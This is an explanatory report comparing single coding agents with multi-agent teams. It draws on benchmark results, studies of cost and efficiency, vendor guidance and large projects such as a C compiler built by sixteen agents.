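The simplest precaution is to let only one agent write each file. Uncoordinated edits account for 213 of the 804 instances that Li and colleagues found, and this rule could prevent many of them. CAID's poor result on simpy, where engineers shared a file, also supports the rule. But Lyu and colleagues told the leads in their long runs never to let two subagents write the same file, and the lead on solar still broke the compiler by itself. The rule also can't divide two features between agents when both belong in one file, as in the Jinja task, so one agent should probably build both.

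Separate workspaces prevent agents from overwriting each other's files, and CAID scored higher with them than with a shared folder. But they only delay conflicts until the merge. The agents in CooperBench had separate copies, and their changes still conflicted. A worktree also isolates only the project's files, so it wouldn't have protected the temporary folder or the copy of git in the clog-cli run. To protect those, each agent would need its own container, an isolated environment with its own system files.

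Another approach is to have the harness enforce the rules that agents agree on. In the Relic system, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a second agent's review and up-to-date test results before anyone merges a change to a shared interface. Once the team adopts the rule, the harness can block a merge that violates it.

Du and colleagues gave new teams the rules that earlier teams had developed. The new teams passed 25.4% of the tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them. Enforcement added 6.5 points over the written rules alone, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 15.6. On the 47 CooperBench tasks with Opus 4.6, pairs solved 13 without Relic and 28 with it. That made up for what the pairs had lost by working separately, but one agent alone solved 26. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes enforcing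 limits on which code each agent may change, but its larger test, on 30 CooperBench tasks, was only planned.

Lyu and colleagues recommend testing the merged program on new inputs instead of repeating stored tests. In the DNA tool, a lead that has just changed the file reader could try all three commands on files with blank lines, no sequences or unusually long ones. Nobody has measured how much this improves a team's score, but 14 of the 15 breaks in shared code got past the agents' existing tests. Testing on new inputs works best with a reference program, which gives the correct output for any new input.

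Cognition itself now uses several agents. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that they work well when one agent writes the code and the others advise it. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. It does best when it has seen none of the writer's conversation, which reverses the 2025 advice to share as much context as possible. Without that conversation, the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and may question an instruction that the writer followed without question. Yan doesn't say how many of the reviewer's warnings are false, or how the finished code compares with code written without this reviewer.

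An agent writing code can also consult another model when it gets stuck. Cognition found this useful when both models were strong, but its own smaller model, SWE-1.5, was poor at choosing when to consult the other model and what questions to send.

Devin can now act as a manager that divides a large task among other Devins, so Cognition hasn't ruled out parallel writing altogether. These managers tended to give overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and they assumed the other agents had the same information they did. Agents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the others unless Cognition had designed the system to make them do so. Yan says each of these problems took dedicated work and the company is still making progress on all of them.

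The evidence from outside Cognition doesn't clearly favor a single writer. Lyu and colleagues tested teams on random ProgramBench tasks and found that GPT-6.1 Sol's teams, whose subagents wrote code, gained more over a single agent than GPT-5.6 Sol's teams, whose leads wrote nearly everything. On CooperBench, a lead and a partner that each wrote a feature also did better than one agent. All of these teams had one lead agent responsible for combining the work, unlike the weaker pairs in CooperBench.

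## Where in a team is extra spending worth most?

On ProgramBench, extra spending is worth most when it goes to exploring the reference program before any agent writes code. Samway and colleagues found this by changing one part of a team at a time: what the subagents do, which model they use, how many there are, and whether they can message each other. They ran each main arrangement three times on all 200 tasks. The teams generally scored higher than one agent, but most cost 3 to 7 times as much and took longer.

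In their harness, all the agents share one set of files, and the lead decides how many subagents to start, up to five. In one version the lead waits while the subagents run, and in another it keeps working.

The researchers divided the job into planning (which includes exploring the reference program), writing the code and checking it. They told the lead which of these to delegate, and it did the rest itself. For the DNA tool, a lead that delegates only planning might have one subagent try `sample` on many files while another tries `reverse`, and then write all the code itself from their reports. The single agent was given a similar instruction to explore, write and then check.

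The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest, all at medium reasoning effort. Luna costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol. The table shows averages per task for a Sol lead that waits for its subagents.

| Work the lead delegates | Sol subagents | Luna subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one agent) | 57.7% in 2.5 min, $0.38 | |
| Planning | 63.4% in 4.7 min, $1.12 | 60.1% in 3.7 min, $0.40 |
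| Writing | 59.6% in 4.3 min, $0.78 | 56.4% in 3.5 min, $0.43 |
| Checking | 60.0% in 5.0 min, $1.07 | 58.7% in 4.2 min, $0.44 |
| All three | 63.1% in 9.5 min, $2.29 | 56.9% in 6.1 min, $0.52 |

### Points per dollar

To compare these arrangements, Samway and colleagues divide a team's extra score by its extra cost:

efficiency = (team score − single-agent score) / (team cost − single-agent cost)

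Using Sol subagents only for planning raises the score by 5.7 points and adds $0.74 per task, or $148 over the 200 tasks. That is a gain of 3.8 points per extra $100. Delegating all three stages raises the score by 5.4 points for $382, or 1.4 points per $100.

One of the cheapest improvements was to tell a single agent to explore, write and then check. A Sol agent that received only the task scored 52.1% for $0.24. With the instruction, it scored 57.7% for $0.38, or about 20 points per extra $100. A team whose lead had no instruction about stages scored 61.8%. The instruction therefore gave one agent more than half of the team's gain over the agent with only the task, for about a seventh of the extra cost.

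The single agents also stopped early, after about 22 tool calls. On the 30 ProgramBench tasks that Lyu and colleagues sampled, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent in Codex worked for 39 minutes and passed 76.2% of the tests. None of these teams passed as high a share on the full benchmark. A more persistent agent might have found much of what the planning subagents found. Samway and colleagues didn't give a single agent a team's budget, so their efficiency figures don't show whether the money would have been better spent on one agent.

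They didn't vary reasoning effort either. In Vals AI's results for GPT-6 Sol, adding a team and raising effort seem about equally good value when starting from one agent at medium effort. Adding a team gained 3.9 points per extra dollar spent on each application, and raising the single agent to maximum effort gained 3.2. Adding a team at maximum effort gained only 0.4.

### Why exploration pays

According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, four leading models used 23 to 34% of their actions on ProgramBench to probe the reference program. Several subagents can probe the program at once without interfering with each other, because none of them needs to edit the code.

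Sol lead agents that delegated only planning gave out about 3.4 assignments per task, all before the first edit. Lead agents that delegated every stage gave out about four before the first edit and another four afterward, but their teams scored no higher.

The result is less clear for Terra. All-Terra teams scored 50.9% when they delegated planning and 53.6% when they delegated everything, compared with 47.1% for one agent. Delegating planning still gained the most per dollar, but delegating everything scored nearly three points higher for more than twice the price.

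When the task supplies a plan, there is less to explore. On 16 Commit0 libraries, where the files and empty functions already exist, delegating the writing was the best single-stage choice in eight of ten setups. This evidence is weak because each setup ran only once and Sol already passed every test on 12 of the 16 libraries.

### Mixing strong and cheap models

Subagents that only explore can use a much cheaper model. With a Sol lead that kept working, adding Luna planners raised the score from 57.7% to 60.5% and added 12 cents per task, while adding Sol planners raised it to 63.6% and added 86 cents. Luna planners produced nearly half the gain of Sol planners for about 14% of the added cost.

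Samway and colleagues also report that a dollar spent on Luna planners gained 13 times as much as a dollar spent on Sol planners. That figure comes from teams whose lead waited. The Luna planners in those teams added only about two cents per task, and dividing by such a small amount exaggerates the difference. When the lead kept working, the ratio was about 3.4.

When Luna subagents wrote code, the score fell to 56.4%, below that of one Sol agent, and the cost rose. A lead agent can check a doubtful report by running the reference program once, but repairing weak code may take much longer.

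A better lead is worth more than better subagents. With Luna planners, a Luna lead scored 42.5%, a Terra lead 51.6% and a Sol lead 60.5%. The team with the Terra lead cost about half as much as one Sol agent but scored six points lower. An all-Terra team that delegated everything scored 54.5% for $1.08, while one Sol agent scored higher for $0.38.

Using cheaper subagents to explore doesn't always raise the score. In the Codex tests by Lyu and colleagues, where one agent worked much longer by itself, a Sol lead with Luna subagents scored slightly lower than Sol alone.

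Giving some of the work to a small model can make an existing team cheaper. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol write the code in Claude Code while a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, investigated and ran tests. On 50 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software changes, the cost per task fell from $2.11 to $0.81, counting the small model's usage at market prices. Each setup solved 29 tasks, but the median time rose from 25 minutes to 38.

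The more expensive setup, Claude Code without Gu and Lin's changes, was already a team. It started Sol subagents on 98% of the tasks, and they accounted for more than half of the cost. Roughly three-fifths of the saving came from a short instruction that told the lead to delegate investigation and testing, write the code itself and take fewer steps.

The instruction mattered even more with a weaker model. MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks alone. With MiniCPM5-2B as a subagent, Sol solved 30 of 50 tasks when the instruction was included, but only 22 without it. The saving also depends on the lead agent. Claude Opus 5.5 already does less of this routine work, and its own cost fell by only 31%, compared with 66% for Sol.

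In other experiments, cheap models wrote the code successfully. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tested models on 200 small repairs from SWE-bench Lite. GPT-5-mini solved 51% alone, 53% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its work, and 62% when Sonnet also directed the exploration and wrote a plan. Sonnet alone solved 60%. When GPT-5-mini directed another copy of itself on 50 of the tasks, the pair solved 42%, compared with 44% for GPT-5-mini alone, so the procedure didn't help without a stronger model in charge. A small repair is easier to specify in advance than a whole program, which may explain why a cheap model writing the code did better here than on ProgramBench.

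*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a much larger test at Cursor, which makes coding tools. Teams of agents rebuilt the database SQLite from an 835-page manual. A run cost $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 writing the code, and $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Both versions eventually passed the entire test suite.

This is consistent with the Luna result, because Composer 2.5 is cheap but not weak. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts Composer 2.5 level with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, whereas Luna working alone scored 37% on ProgramBench and Sol scored 58%. Most of the saving came from using fewer tokens. The mixed team used 2.6 billion tokens and the GPT-5.5 team used 14.7 billion, while the mixed team's average price per token was only about 28% lower.

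*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compared models in different roles on five benchmarks and found that the role limiting a team's performance depends on the type of task. The best role for a strong model may therefore depend on the task too.

### How many subagents?

Samway and colleagues also fixed the size of the team, giving a Sol lead 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna subagents. When the subagents were planners, the score kept rising with team size, by 2.2 points between two and sixteen subagents, to about 61.8%. When they wrote or checked code, the score rose up to four subagents and then leveled off.

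Each planner ran the reference program about seven times whatever the size of the team, so more planners brought back more information. Each writer ran it only about once. As the number of writers grew, their assignments became shorter and Luna wrote more of the code, but the lead still ran the reference five or six times in its final check, whether it had two parts to combine or sixteen. The writers almost never edited the same file, so conflicting edits don't explain why the score stopped rising.

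The team with sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. But the all-Sol team delegated all three stages, which was an expensive way to use Sol. Compared with using Sol subagents only for planning, the Luna planners scored 1.8 points lower and cost about 38% less.

The table shows how much each change gained in teams whose lead kept working. The last column gives the points gained per extra $100 spent across the 200 tasks.

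| Change | Score | Added cost per task | Points per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell one Sol agent to explore, write and check | 52.1 → 57.7% | $0.14 | 20 |
| Add about four Luna planners | 57.7 → 60.5% | $0.12 | 12 |
| Increase the Luna planners to sixteen | 60.5 → 61.8% | $0.27 | 2.4 |
| Or replace the four Luna planners with Sol | 60.5 → 63.6% | $0.74 | 2.1 |
| Have Sol subagents write and check too | 63.6 → 63.2% | $1.31 | None |

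Each fixed team size was tested only once. Benchmark averages for the same setup differed by up to 2.5 points between runs, so the 1.3-point gain from increasing the number of planners to sixteen is uncertain. A single run that let the lead agent launch as many as twenty subagents instead of five also showed no clear gain. Scores changed by at most 1.6 points in either direction, and costs rose by 5 to 17% in seven of ten setups.

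Much larger teams can help on very large programs. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of equal agents six hours on ProgramBench's five hardest tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score was 19.3% for one agent, 20.7% for eight, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. The harness prompted the single agent to keep working, so it didn't score lower because it stopped early.

Zhan and colleagues give no costs, but running 128 agents was probably very expensive. Allowing for their staggered starts, the agents had about 700 hours of working time between them, compared with six for one agent. The gain of 9.5 points therefore came with more than 100 times as much working time.

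### Waiting and sending messages

A lead that keeps working while its subagents run can save time, but it may finish too soon. Without instructions about stages, a Sol lead that waited for its subagents scored 61.8% in 6.5 minutes, and one that kept working scored 55.9% in 2.6 minutes. In the runs Samway and colleagues inspected, the lead that kept working often acted on partial results or ended the task before its subagents finished.

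Telling the lead to collect every report fixed this problem, and Codex has a similar safeguard built in. When teams delegated all three stages, both versions scored about 63%, but the version whose lead kept working finished in 7.6 minutes, compared with 9.5 for the other.

Letting agents message each other while they worked didn't raise scores. In all-Sol teams that delegated every stage, scores changed by +0.4 points (95% interval −0.8 to +1.6). All-Luna teams scored 7.1 points lower with messaging than without it. About half of the Luna subagents' attempts to send a message failed, usually because they used the tool incorrectly or addressed an agent that didn't exist.

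Most messages were progress updates to the lead, which would have received each subagent's final report anyway. Sol subagents sent each other an average of 0.7 messages per task, and encouraging them to collaborate raised this only to 1.0. Their most common question to the lead was where to find the reference program after their own build had overwritten it.

Messaging also didn't help the pairs in CooperBench. Zhan and colleagues built large teams that used messages and shared notes to divide the work, but they didn't test those teams without them, so their results don't show how much messaging contributed to the teams' gains.

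### Other models

The instruction to explore, write and check helped Sol much more than the other models. It raised Terra's score by 1.9 points and Luna's by 2.7. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about two points lower with it, though Samway and colleagues ran the Claude models only once on the full benchmark.

Opus 4.7 leads also rarely delegated. Without instructions about stages, they started fewer than one subagent for every two tasks, and the team scored the same as one agent. When told to delegate every stage, they started only about one subagent per task, but the score rose by 4.3 to 6.3 points at 1.7 to 2 times the cost. Because they delegated so little, some of that gain may come from the different instructions.

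Claude Haiku 4.5 started between two and five subagents per task, but its teams cost about twice as much as one agent and never scored higher. On a smaller set of 30 tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash delegated as readily and gained nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points on those tasks at 2.3 times the cost of working alone.

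## Which tasks and which models gain from a team?

A team helps most when the work divides into separate parts and one agent would leave much of it undone. The broadest study of this question, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about work other than programming. It compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Kim, Gu and colleagues are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied repeated attempts at SWE-bench Verified.

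### Six kinds of work

In the simplest team in the study, three agents work independently and software joins their answers without comparing them. In the second kind, a lead directs three subagents for up to five rounds and checks their work. In the third, three agents debate as equals for three rounds. In the fourth, there is a lead, but the subagents can also message each other. The researchers tested nine models. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the models of late 2026.

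The table shows the average share of tasks solved by one agent and by two of the four teams.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with a lead | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyzing companies) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
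| SWE-bench Verified (small code repairs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The study's best-known figures, +80.8% and −70.0%, are relative changes from a single agent's score. On financial analysis, a team with a lead agent scored 63.1%, up from 34.9% for one agent. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning test, a team of independent agents scored 17.0%, down from 56.8%. No coding product described here combines its agents' work as crudely as that team did, but even the best team on PlanCraft solved only 34.6%.

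The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One subagent can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on its operations. The lead then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, an agent that has to make a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A team split this work among three agents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting, although looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory. The researchers gave the two benchmarks almost equal complexity scores, 0.41 and 0.42, so a task's complexity is a poor guide to whether a team will help.

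Only a small part of the study concerns code. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench supply 80 of the 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, but only 40 of the 390 tasks. With 20 tasks in each, a single task changes a score by five percentage points, and the 95% interval around a typical score extends about 20 points either way. The study also provides almost no evidence about building whole programs, because the repairs in SWE-bench Verified leave little work to divide among agents, and Terminal-Bench includes system administration and security as well as programming.

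### Were the budgets equal?

The teams in Kim and colleagues' study appear to have had a larger computing budget than the single agent. Kim and colleagues say that they gave every arrangement the same budget, with fewer steps for each member of a team and more for an agent working alone. But one agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, while independent agents took 11.4 and the other teams took between 26 and 44. The settings in the appendix also allow one agent ten steps, but allow the three subagents under a lead up to 45 in total.

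One agent had about three times as many successes per token as a team with a lead, although their success rates were nearly the same. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens.

The teams therefore did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft despite doing more work, which makes that result more convincing. The gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret, because the single agent might also have done better with more steps. According to the researchers, it struggled because it looked into sources one at a time and covered too few of them.

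### How far errors spread

The study is also the source of a widely repeated claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a lead. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many answers are wrong. They are based on the tokens in the agents' records, with one agent set at 1. Debating agents scored 7.8, and teams with both a lead and direct messages scored 5.1.

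The difference in failed tasks is much smaller. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and a single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. With a lead agent, the ratio was about 1.01. The success rates behind these ratios match the averages of the four benchmarks that don't involve code, so the 17.2 and 4.4 figures probably come from those benchmarks too.

A lead that checks its subagents' work seems to catch some mistakes. In 16 to 25% of cases, a single agent left out information it had already established, compared with 8.3% for a team with a lead. Adding direct messages between subagents raised the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% under a lead alone to 12.4%.

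### Does a stronger agent leave less to gain?

The study's main conclusion is that adding agents tends to lower the score once one agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 results. In that model, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which one agent's score exceeds the average. The effect is positive when one agent does badly and negative when it does well. It crosses zero at z = 0.17, which the researchers translate into a score of about 45%.

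The crossing point is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and the ends of that interval would put the crossing at z = −0.31 and z = 0.66. Results from the same benchmark also tend to resemble each other, so the 260 results carry less information than 260 independent ones. When the researchers allow for this in the preprint, the p-value for the 0.236 rises from 0.004 to 0.105, so chance could explain it.

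The preprint nevertheless calls the conclusion its most robust finding, because one agent's score remains a significant predictor in the stricter test. But that result shows only that teams do better on tasks where one agent also does better, not that they have less to gain on those tasks. Arrangements that spread errors do comparatively worse where one agent's score is high, and this related effect does pass the stricter test (p = 0.030).

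In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". They report that it correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with 20 tasks per combination. On Terminal-Bench, one agent averaged 34.4%, well below the threshold, yet the team with a lead agent did worse and independent agents gained less than one percentage point. A low score for one agent may therefore mean that some team could help, without guaranteeing that a particular team will.

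Three newer models give a better idea of what "stronger" has to mean here. The researchers tested them on BrowseComp-Plus after fitting the model.

| Model | One agent | Best of four teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

All three models have the same score on a general index of ability, higher than any of the nine original models. The two Gemini models still gained 14 points, because they did poorly at this task when working alone. One agent's results on similar tasks are therefore more useful than the model's general ranking for deciding whether to start a team. Picking the best of four teams exaggerates the gains somewhat.

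The same test gives less support to another of the study's claims, that its predictive model identifies the best arrangement in 87% of cases not used to fit it. For all three newer language models, it predicted that the team with both a lead and direct messages would do best, but that team never did. With GPT-5.2, that team did worse than one agent.

Evidence from programming mostly supports the idea that stronger agents gain less from working in a team. In Vals AI's test, raising GPT-6 Sol's reasoning effort from medium to maximum cut the team's gain over a single agent from 7.3 points to 1.4 on the same 50 applications. On ProgramBench's hard tasks, the gain was smaller with GPT-6.1 Sol than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Such declines are partly due to the limit on scores, since an agent that already passes 90% of the tests can gain at most ten points. But on those hard tasks, the team also eliminated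 a smaller share of the single agent's failures, down from about 20% to 11%.

The random ProgramBench tasks showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 1.2 points from a team and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 4.7, although more than half of the 4.7 came from one program. A weak model may also be unable to use a team well. In Samway and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but gained nothing. The models that gain most may be those that can manage subagents but still miss a lot when working alone.

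### Why research divides better than code

Anthropic's research system, which it described in June 2025, is the best-known success for a team of agents. A lead agent sends subagents to search for different parts of the answer to a question, then writes up what they find. According to Cornelißen, the team did 90.2% better than one agent in Anthropic's own evaluation. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The evaluation didn't give the single agent the same token budget, so much of the gain may come from using more tokens, especially since Anthropic found that token use explained most of the variation in performance.

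Anthropic warned in the same article that "most coding tasks involve fewer truly parallelizable tasks than research". Lyu and colleagues give two reasons why teams have done well at searching, solving math problems and finding security flaws. A correct result is easy to recognize, so a lead can choose it from among many, and the pieces don't have to work together. If one subagent fails to find a company's revenue for 2024, the report's other findings are still usable. But none of the DNA tool's three commands works if the subagent writing its file reader fails.

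Web search and programming may call for different teams. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues paired strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies tested, a weak lead with strong subagents scored two to five points higher than a strong lead with weak subagents. The differences are small for 100 tasks, but Samway and colleagues found the opposite on ProgramBench, where a better lead helped more than better subagents. A plausible reason is that subagents do most of the searching in a web task, while the lead on a programming team has to combine the subagents' work into one working program.

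Some programming tasks are more like research than others. Samway and colleagues found subagents most valuable for exploring a reference program, which is a search. Reviewing code is also closer to research, because a reviewer lists problems and doesn't have to fit its work into anyone else's.

### Hard programs or easy ones?

In the two most detailed studies of ProgramBench, Lyu and colleagues found that teams helped mostly on hard tasks, while Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy ones. Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model doesn't explain the conflict.

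The harness is the most likely reason, because it affected how long an agent worked before stopping. At medium reasoning effort in Samway and colleagues' harness, an agent working alone stopped after about 20 tool calls and two and a half minutes, compared with 39 minutes in Codex. Their teams made between 44 and 140 calls.

A simplified example shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose an easy program has 20 features and a hard one has 200. Each check lets an agent get one more feature right, and a team makes three times as many checks as one agent.

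| | Easy program | Hard program |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that stops after 10 checks | 50% | 5% |
| Its team, with 30 checks | 100% | 15% |
| One agent that stops after 40 checks | 100% | 20% |
| Its team, with 120 checks | 100% | 60% |

When agents stop early, the team gains 50 points on the easy program and 10 on the hard one. When they work longer, the team gains nothing on the easy program and 40 points on the hard one. Both studies' findings could therefore be correct for the agents they tested.

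Some other results fit this explanation. Opus 5.5 works for a long time alone, and its team gained nothing on the easier programs. On the five hardest, Zhan and colleagues' teams gained little with eight agents and much more with 32, so a small team may do too little extra work to help on the largest programs. The results for GPT-6 Sol fit less well. It stopped sooner than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its team gained more on hard tasks and less on the others.

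Differences in the prompts probably matter less. Samway and colleagues report larger gains on easy tasks than on harder ones across their configurations. These include configurations with a short prompt that left delegation to the lead agent, as Lyu and colleagues' prompt did.

Another possible reason is that "hard" can mean different things. Lyu and colleagues use ProgramBench's ratings, which depend on the length of the original source code and how much other software the program needs to run. But a short program that follows obscure rules can be harder to write than a long, repetitive one. Lyu and colleagues also count 18 hard tasks in their release of the benchmark, while the SpecFirst study counts 29. If one study sorted programs by size and another by how well a single agent did, the same runs could give different answers.

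Samway and colleagues' result also rests on more evidence. It comes from repeated runs on the full benchmark, while Lyu and colleagues' random sample contains only ten hard programs. In Lyu and colleagues' separate experiment on 16 hard programs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol gained more from a team than they did across the whole random sample, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that hard tasks didn't gain more on NL2Repo-Bench because agents there have no reference program, so extra subagents have nothing to check against. In Li and colleagues' study, gains tended to be larger on larger programs, but that trend doesn't settle the question because it compares different benchmarks. A direct test would run both harnesses on the same programs, with one agent working for a short time in some runs and a long time in others.

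### Advice to use fewer agents

Anthropic sells several ways to run a team, but it now advises some customers to use fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026), published on October 22, explains when to fold subagents into the main agent's loop. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) summarizes the argument, which is mainly about agents that handle business tasks. Many companies have built systems that mirror their organization chart, with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns, each from a different department.

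A customer who wants a refund for a parcel that arrived damaged may need three subagents. Each handoff between subagents relies on a summary, which can leave out details such as the fact that the customer has already sent a photograph. Departments also build overlapping subagents, and each department tests its own part while nobody measures whether the customer got the refund. If the departments share one set of instructions instead, each adds its own rules until some contradict others.

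Anthropic recommends a single agent that loads what it needs during the job. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work, such as processing a return, which the agent reads only when that work comes up. Tool search likewise lets the agent load tools only when it needs them. According to KIberblick, Anthropic found that this approach was often better than either a team or one enormous prompt, and usually cheaper and faster. One customer measured it as about twice as fast as its earlier team. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and these are reports from its own projects, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

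The advice concerns subagents that specialize by subject, and it doesn't rule out using subagents to keep a conversation short. Anthropic's April guide to Claude Code recommends considering subagents for side tasks, such as finding out how an existing service checks passwords. Anthropic is more cautious about full agent teams, which Cornelißen describes as experimental and switched off by default.

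Neubig had already made the case for a single coding agent in 2024, in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, based on building OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Neubig's example is CodeR, a system that repairs software with five agents. A manager plans, and the other four each handle one step: reproducing the fault, finding the files responsible, editing them and verifying the repair. The verifier can't search the code to check its answer, because only the agent that finds the files has the search tools. The agents also pass on summaries that leave out useful details, and developers have to maintain five sets of instructions.

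Neubig proposed giving one agent all the tools and putting all the instructions into one prompt, as OpenHands did at the time. A longer prompt costs more, and irrelevant text could distract the model. The alternative was to retrieve only the instructions a task needs, which Neubig considered an open research question. Anthropic's skills are a practical version of that idea.

Neubig still saw a use for several agents when one has access to private information that the others shouldn't see, or when they act for different people, such as a buyer and a seller.

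OpenHands has since found a third use for teams. In *Automating Large-Scale Refactors with Parallel Agents*, its co-founder Brennan (2025) recommends several agents for maintenance projects too large for one agent to finish, such as modernizing old code throughout a company. Each agent needs a limited task, a separate workspace and a clear statement of what its task depends on. People also have to check the results often enough that mistakes don't pile up. Neubig later helped build CAID, which avoids the fixed roles that the earlier article criticized.

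Advice of this kind may soon go out of date. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these stop being true as models improve. If a company built a team because an older model stopped too early or lost track of long conversations, it would have to retest a single agent with each new model to know whether the team is still worth its cost.

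## What do the largest programs built by agent teams show?

Teams of agents have written very large programs in days or weeks that would probably have taken one agent months. Their builders rarely ran a single agent for comparison, so these projects provide much less evidence about whether a team writes better code than one agent for the same amount of work.

| Project | Agents | Running time | Single-agent run | Reported cost |
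|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 16 | 2 weeks | None reported | Just under $20,000 |
| Web browser (Cursor) | Hundreds or more | About a week | Tried first, without success | Trillions of tokens |
| Copy of the document converter pandoc (Microsoft) | 1,024 | 6 hours | Yes, with the same time limit | None |
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | 10,000 | 88 hours | None | 130 billion tokens |

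The last project is a mathematical proof, not a program, but it is the largest team of the four.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a processor can run, for the C language. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. After two weeks, they had about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the database SQLite, the video game Doom, and a version of Linux that starts on three families of processors. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

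The team had no lead agent, and the agents couldn't message one another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and a simple loop started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent saved a text file with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt` in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second choose another. When an agent finished its task, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared version and deleted the text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

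Every session began with an empty context, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes in the project. The test software printed only a few lines at a time to avoid filling the context. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples.

Carlini gave some agents jobs other than extending the compiler. One merged duplicate code, because agents often reimplemented existing functions. Another criticized the design as an experienced Rust programmer might, and a third wrote documentation.

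### Dividing the Linux kernel

At first the work was easy to divide, because hundreds of tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But the agents couldn't divide the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in this way because it is a single large program. All 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, so the extra agents didn't help.

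Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A C compiler translates each source file separately, so GCC can compile some of a kernel's files and the agents' compiler can compile the others. The test software gave most of the files to GCC and a random selection to the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly.

If, for example, the agents' compiler handles 64 files and the kernel fails to start, the software recompiles 32 of those files with GCC. If the kernel now starts, the problem was in one of those 32. If it still fails, at least one of the other 32 is at fault. Six halvings can narrow 64 files to one. The agents started with different selections of files, so they found different bugs and could work at the same time. Later they also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

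This check is more powerful than what the reference programs in ProgramBench allow. Those programs run only as a whole, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which part of the new program caused it, whereas GCC could compile individual files in place of the new compiler. The same method would probably suit a company replacing an old system piece by piece, but a team building something new has no working parts to swap in.

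### What the compiler cost, and what it still couldn't do

The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 per session and 20 cents per line of code. Carlini considers the total a fraction of what writing the compiler by hand would have cost. The total leaves out Carlini's own time, most of which went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini found good test suites, wrote scripts to build other people's software, and added tests after seeing the agents make new kinds of mistakes. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. Because of this work, the "Almost" in the headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate.

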